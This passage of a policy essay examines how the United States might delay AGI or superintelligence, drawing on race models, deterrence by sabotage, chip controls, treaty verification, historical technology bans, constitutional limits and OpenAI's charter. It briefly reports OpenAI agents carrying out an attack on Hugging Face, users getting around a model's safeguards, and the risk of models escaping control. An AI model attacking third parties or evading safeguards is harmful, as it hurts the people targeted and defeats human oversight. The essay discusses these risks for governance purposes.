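Suppose full caution takes 12 months and the leader is six months ahead, so Δ is 0.5. If e is 1, the leader takes only half the precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. If e is 0.5, the leader takes all of them. A longer lead therefore makes the race safer, and so does anything that makes losing less frightening. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, since a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Inspectors could therefore make the race more dangerous by revealing how capable each country's models are.

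In that model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows it to be much worse. The paper assumes that a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the results of its formulas for a winner-takes-all contest, using the lower of the paper's two example levels of technological uncertainty.

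| Harm from a catastrophe, compared with the gain from a safe win | Evenly matched countries | One country with a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | Both race | Both race |
| Twice as large | Both race or both hold back | Only the leader holds back |
| Five times as large | Both race or both hold back | Both hold back |
| Ten times as large | Both hold back | Both hold back |

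In the model, a big lead can help or hurt, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good, the leader holds back whatever its rival does, and the rival then does best to hold back too. If it is only twice as bad, the rival keeps racing in the hope of overtaking. The leader still holds back because racing is too dangerous, even though its chance of winning falls from 90% to 67%.

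The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The model gives little support for a prohibition, because a country that holds back in the model still develops superintelligence but takes full precautions. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, but their evidence comes mostly from Western countries in 2023 and 2024. One of their main examples is President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

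*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence while granting its supporters' assumption that the first owner would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be ruinous if it escaped control, and anyone who did control it could overthrow their own government. The paper concludes that countries that understood these dangers should prefer that nobody build it.

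Their example of a trust dilemma gives each country 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. (The printed table swaps the last two values, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a country if the chance that its rival will cooperate is above about 11%. The threshold is so low because the example assumes that winning alone is worth very little, an assumption Trump would dispute.

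Katzke and Futerman admit that a threat to all humanity might not be enough to restrain a government. If American leaders saw a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence but a 20% chance that China would build one if they didn't, and thought the two outcomes equally bad, they would build it. Only a credible prospect that China would also hold back could change their decision.

The "whoever wins AI wins" argument for racing also applies much better to superintelligence than to AGI. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it first, in which case being a few months behind would matter less.

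### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that don't trust each other could threaten each other instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that each country should be ready to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Its actions could escalate from espionage and covert cyberattacks to bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that no country will start a nuclear war that would destroy both sides.

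*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out how the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. A dangerous AI project is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it may look like ordinary commercial research until very late. OpenAI's own staff took weeks to understand what their agents were doing before the Hugging Face attack, and a foreign intelligence service would know less. Destroying a data centre also achieves little if someone has already copied the model weights.

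Sabotage meant to prevent a war could easily start one. Katzke and Futerman count a limited attack on data centres or chip factories among the main dangers of a race, because an attacker might wrongly expect the other side not to escalate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Even if deterrence worked, it would stop only a sudden bid for dominance, and companies could keep moving towards AGI.

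### How far ahead the United States is

A country with a long lead can delay for some time without losing it, even if its rival keeps going. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how much later a Chinese model reaches the same score as an American one.

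The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Chinese companies make many of the best open models, but Anthropic thinks they have begun to keep their strongest ones private, so this gap may not be a good guide to China's position. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American systems were "at least several months ahead".

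All three estimates predate the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November. If American progress has doubled in speed and Chinese progress hasn't, the lead is growing. Comparisons of publicly available models can also understate the lead, because they leave out models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of Chinese models if Chinese companies train them to do well on the tests.

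The table uses seven months as a rough figure and compares it with the delays under discussion.

| Delay | Length | Compared with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps with research | 14 days | 7% |
| Anthropic's postponement of pretraining | At least six weeks | At least 20% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days for each model | 28% to 42% each time |
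| Extra time Amodei hopes to gain | One to two years | 1.7 to 3.4 times as long |
| Sanders and Casar pause | Until a new department is ready | Probably longer |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed halt | Potentially decades | Far longer |

The voluntary delays use up little of the lead, but delays from a legally required wait for every model would accumulate. If building a successor takes six months and the wait adds a full three, a rival that still takes six months gains three months with each generation and could close a seven-month gap in as little as 21 months. With a 60-day wait, it would need at least 28 months.

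Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The present US lead over China is shorter than that. He also says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the lead, but this can be true only if the lead grows or China also slows down.

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones partly by distilling American models. If Anthropic is right, an American pause would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have no new American models to distill, and they would take longer than seven months to pull ahead. Nobody knows how much longer, since Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers.

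### Chip controls

The most obvious way to extend a delay abroad is to limit the supply of chips. American companies design the best AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to these chips and machines the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

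Anthropic cites an analysis finding that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites found that tighter chip controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If effective computing grows 12-fold a year, as the previous section assumes, an 11-fold advantage amounts to a lead of about a year. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, the same amount of time Amodei wants to gain. His plan for slowing down therefore depends heavily on the chip controls.

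Smugglers evade those controls by moving chips into China, and Chinese companies can rent computing in data centres elsewhere. American policy has also been inconsistent. Six days after Chhabra testified, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that whoever wins AI wins. In 2026, the Commerce Department restricted models much more tightly than Trump had restricted chips, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two latest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order makes distillation harder, but it also shuts out allies whose help the United States needs to control chipmaking equipment.

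Chip controls also make negotiation harder. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Anthropic replies that talks go best when the United States is well ahead. In the Roussel model, Anthropic's claim holds only if Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be far worse than winning would be good. If they fear a catastrophe only moderately, a wider gap gives them more reason to race.

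The United States could instead use access to chips as a reward. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that do the same, and deny countries that refuse the means to build it. China would then benefit from regulating its own AI, but it would have to trust that the next US president would honor the agreement.

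### What inspectors could detect

Sanders's model for a deal with China is the nuclear treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987. It eliminated a class of missiles that had no civilian use, and inspectors could count them and watch them being destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it.

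AI in general is more like biology than missiles, because civilians and soldiers use the same chips and models. Katzke and Futerman concede that a treaty on all AI would probably fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because they expect it to need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Inspectors could also examine power supplies and chip sales, and whistle-blowers might report hidden projects.

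Satellites show where a large data centre is but not what its chips are calculating, and smaller sites may not stand out at all. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them could therefore complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, in

10²⁵ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about nine and a half months. They would draw roughly 1.4 megawatts, including cooling, which plenty of ordinary industrial buildings use. Satellites alone could not enforce that threshold in China.

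Tracking the chips would help. A chip could answer a signal from a trusted server, and because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that someone had smuggled the chip to another continent, but not whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the data centre, or tamper-resistant monitoring devices on the hardware. Either might expose commercial and military secrets, and rival governments have never tried such a system on AI chips.

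The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement shows how much surveillance a strict treaty might need. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies. A cluster that size would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but the limit is set low in case better methods make small clusters more dangerous.

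The agreement would also restrict research into those methods, which is much harder to police than chips because a few people can do it with ordinary computers and a whiteboard. Governments would have to track what AI researchers were working on. The drafters acknowledge that their plan could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is more dangerous in this respect. They also admit that the plan would expose sensitive information and give up the American lead, and suggest introducing it in stages.

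But verification doesn't have to be perfect. In a trust dilemma, each country will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. The country that is ahead also has time to respond to cheating. If the United States were seven months ahead and inspectors found a secret Chinese project three months after it began, American companies could restart before China overtook them. China has no such margin, so it would probably insist on stricter inspections of American companies than the United States would need of Chinese ones.

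The United States and China would also have to deal with governments that refused to join them. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Before using force, a coalition that included the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries could withhold chips, and very few other countries could build a frontier system without those chips.

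### The dialogue with China

Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the next meeting by November.

The talks' name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, and China's statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, but neither promised to limit superintelligence.

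By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. Shared tests might eventually help verify an agreement, but nothing he described would slow AI development in either country.

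Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results may be close to the most that relations currently allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said China is behind but close enough to believe that it can catch up. In the models, mutual restraint depends on trust in roughly this situation.

The think tank IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Without this work, the two countries could not quickly agree to slow down after a serious accident, and the work would have little downside if they never reached such an agreement.

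Even the incident channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He suggested one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The reporting duties in the AI Kill Switch Act would provide part of the American system, and Congress could impose them without waiting for China.

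## Earlier US prohibitions and the constitutional limits

The United States has delayed or barred several technologies without waiting for other countries to agree. Some of these restrictions lasted for decades, while people got around others almost immediately. They help show whether a delay to AGI could hold. A delay would also have to be constitutional, and courts have ruled on very few of the questions that would decide this.

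### Five earlier restrictions

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried most about bacteria that might acquire new toxins, antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. The request had no legal force, but laboratories around the world seem to have complied. The moratorium ended after seven months, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced it with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants.

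Those later rules pushed some work abroad. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because he could not get the required containment at home. Genentech, a new California company, beat him by building the gene chemically, a method the strictest rules did not cover.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 applied to everyone in the country. It gave a federal commission sole ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it, so no company could build a power reactor. It also made information on certain nuclear subjects secret as soon as anyone produced it, a doctrine known as "born secret". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research. Congress wanted an American nuclear industry, so it ended the ban on private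 reactors with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies run them under licence. The secrecy rules remain in force.

Neither act slowed the development of weapons. The American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than 1,000 in 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and Britain, which the 1946 act had cut off from American research, followed in 1952. A law that put AGI under government control could change who built it without delaying it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers also draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control. One is that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

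Since 1973 a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule has barred civil aircraft, foreign and American, from flying faster than sound over US land. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but only 14 entered airline service. High fuel costs would probably have limited sales even without the rule, but losing the routes across America reduced them further. Although the rule restricted only the use of supersonic aircraft, it discouraged their development everywhere because the American market was so large. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it.

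The pause on gain-of-function research was much narrower. In October 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious in mammals. Privately funded laboratories could carry on, though officials asked them not to. The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. In 2016, NIH decided that work on hybrid bat coronaviruses by the American group EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause, so related research continued in China, partly with American money. Critics still dispute that decision. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a process for reviewing proposals one by one.

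Congress has never banned human cloning, although hardly any members defended cloning babies. State bans, federal funding limits and the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority restrain human cloning instead. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but they stalled in the Senate because senators disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research too. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way if its sponsors insist on including today's models.

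Since December 2015, Congress has used an annual budget provision to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of gene editing that children would inherit. These trials cannot legally start without the agency's review. Congress has kept renewing the provision, which would otherwise expire. The work has gone ahead elsewhere at least once. In 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an American start-up, Preventive, had looked into editing embryos in the United Arab Emirates.

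### How AGI compares

| Technology | Commercial value at the time | Capable actors | Visibility | Definition | Agreement on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Little yet | Dozens of laboratories | Low, but specialists knew one another | Clear list of experiments | Broad agreement to wait for precautions |
| Nuclear technology | Uncertain for power | One country, then three by 1952 | Large plants | Clear, based on materials | Nearly complete for weapons |
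| Supersonic flight over land | Doubtful | A few aircraft makers | Audible for miles | Exact | Broad |
| Gain-of-function research | Little | Dozens of laboratories | Low outside grant applications | Disputed | Experts divided |
| Cloning and inherited gene editing | Small so far | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until a birth | Mostly clear | Broad on safety, divided on embryo research |
| AGI | Very high | A few companies now, more as costs fall | Large data centres, but not what they compute | Disputed | Experts divided |

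AGI differs most from the other cases in its commercial value. In 1974 nobody had a recombinant DNA product to sell, and researchers lost little by waiting because their competitors waited too. The NIH guidelines and the gain-of-function pause also worked through grants, and grant conditions would not bind an AI company that pays for its own data centres. Congress would need a rule that covers privately funded work, as the atomic and supersonic rules did.

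The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best precedent for a short pause, since a few scientists knew which experiments worried them and had a plan for making them safer. It offers less support for requiring companies to pause until scientists solve alignment. The supersonic rule is the best evidence that a restriction can last. Instruments could measure its limit, and people on the ground could hear violations. Aguirre wants AI prohibitions to be defined as crisply as possible, and a limit on training compute comes closest. Unlike the speed of sound, though, a useful compute threshold needs revising.

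The gain-of-function pause is evidence against the feasibility of delaying AGI, because its definition was disputed and it left private and foreign laboratories free to continue. The atomic acts are stronger evidence against it, since they covered the technology with the greatest military value and the US government itself raced to develop it. The limits on inherited gene editing are mildly encouraging. They have lasted 11 years, but few parents have asked for the procedure, while millions of people already use AI. Aguirre warns that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving. But training a frontier model abroad would be harder than opening a clinic there, because the company would have to move many chips as well as its staff.

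Enforcement would also become harder after somebody built a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes a plan that builds on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. The plan requires inspectors to monitor what chips run, as well as what they train, once catastrophically dangerous systems exist. Regulators of supersonic airliners never faced this problem, because an airliner can't be copied onto other aircraft the way a model can be copied onto other chips.

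### What lists of restraint can show

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. By October 2023, the group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, included three cases it had investigated: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The list included human genetic engineering only as a plausible case, which the group had not investigated.

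The group chose cases in which somebody held back, so its list can show that restraint happens but not how often. A list of ten successes would look the same whether campaigners had tried to stop 12 technologies or 100. Estimating the odds of restraint on AGI would require a list of failed attempts too. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) also counts actors who merely hesitated or showed caution, which makes successes easier to find.

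Selection also works in the other direction, because technologies that nobody built leave fewer traces than ones like the atomic bomb. Histories of invention therefore probably make progress look more inevitable than it was. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, reviewed earlier bans in *What Technology Wants* (2010) and concluded that prohibition usually only postpones a technology, which would be enough for someone who wants a few years of delay.

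A more serious problem with the comparison is that the benefits forgone would have been spread across the whole world, whereas AGI developers expect to keep a good deal of the value they create. AI Impacts puts the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering, and at a similar total for trials that could have sped up COVID-19 vaccines. But no drug company would have earned trillions of dollars from a faster trial, so its incentive to run one was much smaller than the total value.

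Some of the cases also suggest restraint can be a mistake. AI Impacts estimates that the failure to run the vaccine trials led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. In the LessWrong thread *What policies have most thoroughly crippled otherwise…*, one contributor argues that nuclear safety rules limited innovation and made nuclear power only marginally safer.

AI Impacts attributes restraint on nuclear power partly to local opposition that grew into national movements, and partly to accidents that served as warnings. Opposition to data centres is roughly comparable to the first, and the attack on Hugging Face to the second. But each country made its own decision about nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987 and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, while France, which borders both, kept its own.

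### The commerce power and free speech

Congress may regulate commerce among the states, and that power almost certainly covers frontier AI. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid patients from growing marijuana at home for their own use because such crops, taken together, affect a national market. AI companies buy chips and sell services across the country, so their connection to interstate commerce is much stronger. *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, an essay from Vanderbilt's law school, cites the view that AI development is inherently interstate. *Raich* also helps justify the ban on possession in the Sanders and Casar bill, though no court has applied it to someone who keeps a model for private use.

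Free speech is a harder question. The leading case on software, *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), concerned a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court held that he did not need an export licence, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does when it runs.

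The code that engineers write to train a model would probably get the same protection. The argument for protecting the model's weights is weaker, because people do not exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers. Training looks more like running an industrial process than publishing a book. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech, and no court appears to have decided whether training is.

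In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Barthold argues for broad protection because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to display as expression. Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), reasoning that a developer does not know what a model will say, so the model's answers do not communicate the developer's ideas. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

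Even if Barthold is right about outputs, Congress could still limit training. The most useful precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices assumed the First Amendment applied but used intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important public purpose and a reasonably close fit between the law and that purpose. They also gave weight to Congress's judgement about national security. A pause on training runs above 10²⁵ operations has a good chance of passing that test because it applies regardless of the content of a model's outputs.

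The bill's ban on models that can deceive people or help to design weapons is more open to a First Amendment challenge, because regulators would have to judge the content of a model's output. A court might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly drawn law. Congress can sometimes meet that standard too. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent.

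A ban on publishing AI research would be the hardest to defend. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. The danger from a hydrogen bomb was also much better established than the danger from superintelligence is now.

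If courts did treat models as speech, a licensing system would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge. The Supreme Court set similar requirements for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A pause that lasts until a new department has filled its posts has no deadline, so its sponsors would be wise to add one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that First Amendment protection, if it applied, would not rule out regulation. The institute favours a halt, but it presents the paper as a starting point for future work, and the whole field seems to be at a similarly early stage.

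EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same concerns. But winning that argument in court might lead to stricter controls. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a LessWrong post from summer 2026, predicts that if judges stopped the government from controlling how people use a powerful model, the government would prevent companies from training one.

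The First Amendment stops officials from punishing a developer for its opinions. In *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), a federal court ruled for Anthropic against the Department of War. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and had in effect permanently barred it from federal work without prior notice. The ruling protects what Anthropic says about the use of its technology but does not decide whether a model is speech.

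### Compensation for assets made worthless

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A law that makes property less valuable usually doesn't count as a taking. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer lost most of the value of his brewery when the state banned alcohol, and the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court let the government forbid the sale of eagle feathers that traders already owned, partly because they could still keep or display them.

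Later cases give owners more protection. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must generally pay when a rule removes all of a piece of land's economic value. But the Court also warned in *Lucas* that owners of other kinds of property should expect new rules that might make their property worthless. Under *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government must pay if it takes possession of personal property, in that case raisins.

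The government would probably not owe companies compensation for a pause on training. Companies would keep their data centres and, under the Sanders and Casar bill, could go on selling most of their released models. When owners lose only part of their property's value, courts consider how much they lost, what they could reasonably have expected when they invested, and the kind of government action involved. AI executives who have publicly asked for regulation would struggle to argue that they did not expect it.

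Weights are a less certain case. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that AI companies rely heavily on trade secrecy because copyright doesn't protect weights and patents seldom suit them. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so forcing a company to publish its weights could well be a taking. xAI made a similar claim against a California law on disclosing training data. A judge refused to block that law in March 2026, finding no threat to any actual trade secret, and xAI appealed. Musser recommends letting companies claim compensation through arbitration, which would make courts less likely to strike down a whole statute.

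An order to destroy a model would remove all its value, but governments have sometimes done this to other property without compensating the owners. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order the destruction of cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to apple orchards. In 2020, a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's ban on possessing rapid-fire gun devices, although owners got no compensation. Destroying a model that had escaped control would presumably be easier to justify than destroying the cedars. It would be harder to justify if the model was capable but had harmed nobody. No court has decided either case.

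### Vague crimes

A criminal law must tell people what it forbids and give police and prosecutors some standard to apply. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened defendants' sentences if their past crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court objected that judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was.

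The bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence has a similar weakness, because a judge would have to imagine a future system and guess whether the present one could lead to it. The list of six traits makes the ban clearer, though "greatly" accelerating research is still a matter of degree. But the Court said in *Johnson* that juries may apply inexact standards such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, so a prosecutor could point to test results from a real model.

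Requiring proof of recklessness also helps the bill, since defendants who ignored a known risk will find it harder to claim they had no warning. But people cannot knowingly risk breaking a rule if nobody can tell what it means. The 10²⁵ threshold largely avoids this problem, so Congress could reserve the longest prison terms for violations of that limit and use civil penalties for the traits.

### Delegation and the order of June 2026

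Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court applied it again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three. Congress can even let officials define part of a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs under a statute that listed what he had to consider. A secretary who adjusts a computing threshold would have similar power, and a similar list would help the bill survive a constitutional challenge.

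Two other decisions make it risky to rely on old statutes. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, argues that if courts apply the *West Virginia* rule to AI, only explicit legislation will provide a durable basis for federal restrictions. A new statute that plainly authorised a pause in training should satisfy both decisions, but courts would still decide what "greatly" means unless Congress gave the secretary authority to define it.

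*The Once and Future Fable 5* reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to stop the president from freely dismissing commissioners, except at the Federal Reserve. A president who opposed an AI pause could therefore remove the people enforcing it, even if Congress had set up a separate commission.

Ordinary rulemaking may also be too slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. If computing efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold would be about twice as high as intended by the time it took effect. Congress can exempt the agency from these steps.

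The executive branch has already restricted access to AI models without any new law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by turning both models off for everyone. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order followed a warning that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The department let selected institutions use Mythos again within two weeks and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

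Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Export rules cover the release of technology, but a customer who types a question never sees the model's weights. The department also applied a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries to foreign nationals from every country. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether the order was legal.

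## OpenAI's mission in its documents and conduct

Congress could force OpenAI to delay AGI, but OpenAI could also choose to. Its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, doesn't obviously forbid delay. The earlier wording was more clearly about building AI. In its tax filings for 2021 to 2023, OpenAI's non-profit gave its mission as building general-purpose AI.

### How the wording changed

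OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 with the goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to "benefit humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." They were preparing for human-level AI at least as much as promising to build it. They thought it might one day come within reach, and by then they wanted there to be a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

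The Charter of April 2018 introduced the present wording of the mission. It also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is normally a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. A beneficiary can sue a trustee who breaks this duty, but humanity can't sue OpenAI. The Charter is a statement of principles, separate from the corporate charter that OpenAI filed in Delaware.

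OpenAI's Charter makes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The promise was meant to prevent a race. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Keeping the promise would end a race but might not delay AGI. It could even bring AGI forward, since OpenAI's staff and computers would be helping the leader. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and it has never announced that one met the condition.

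The promise may no longer stand. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles without repeating the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise intact. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, so it ought to say whether it has dropped the promise.

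*Our principles* makes a looser commitment on the same subject. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work." This covers more situations than the old promise did, because the problems can be social as well as technical and OpenAI need not be losing a race. But Altman did not say what would trigger the commitment, or what OpenAI would do if the others refused to cooperate.

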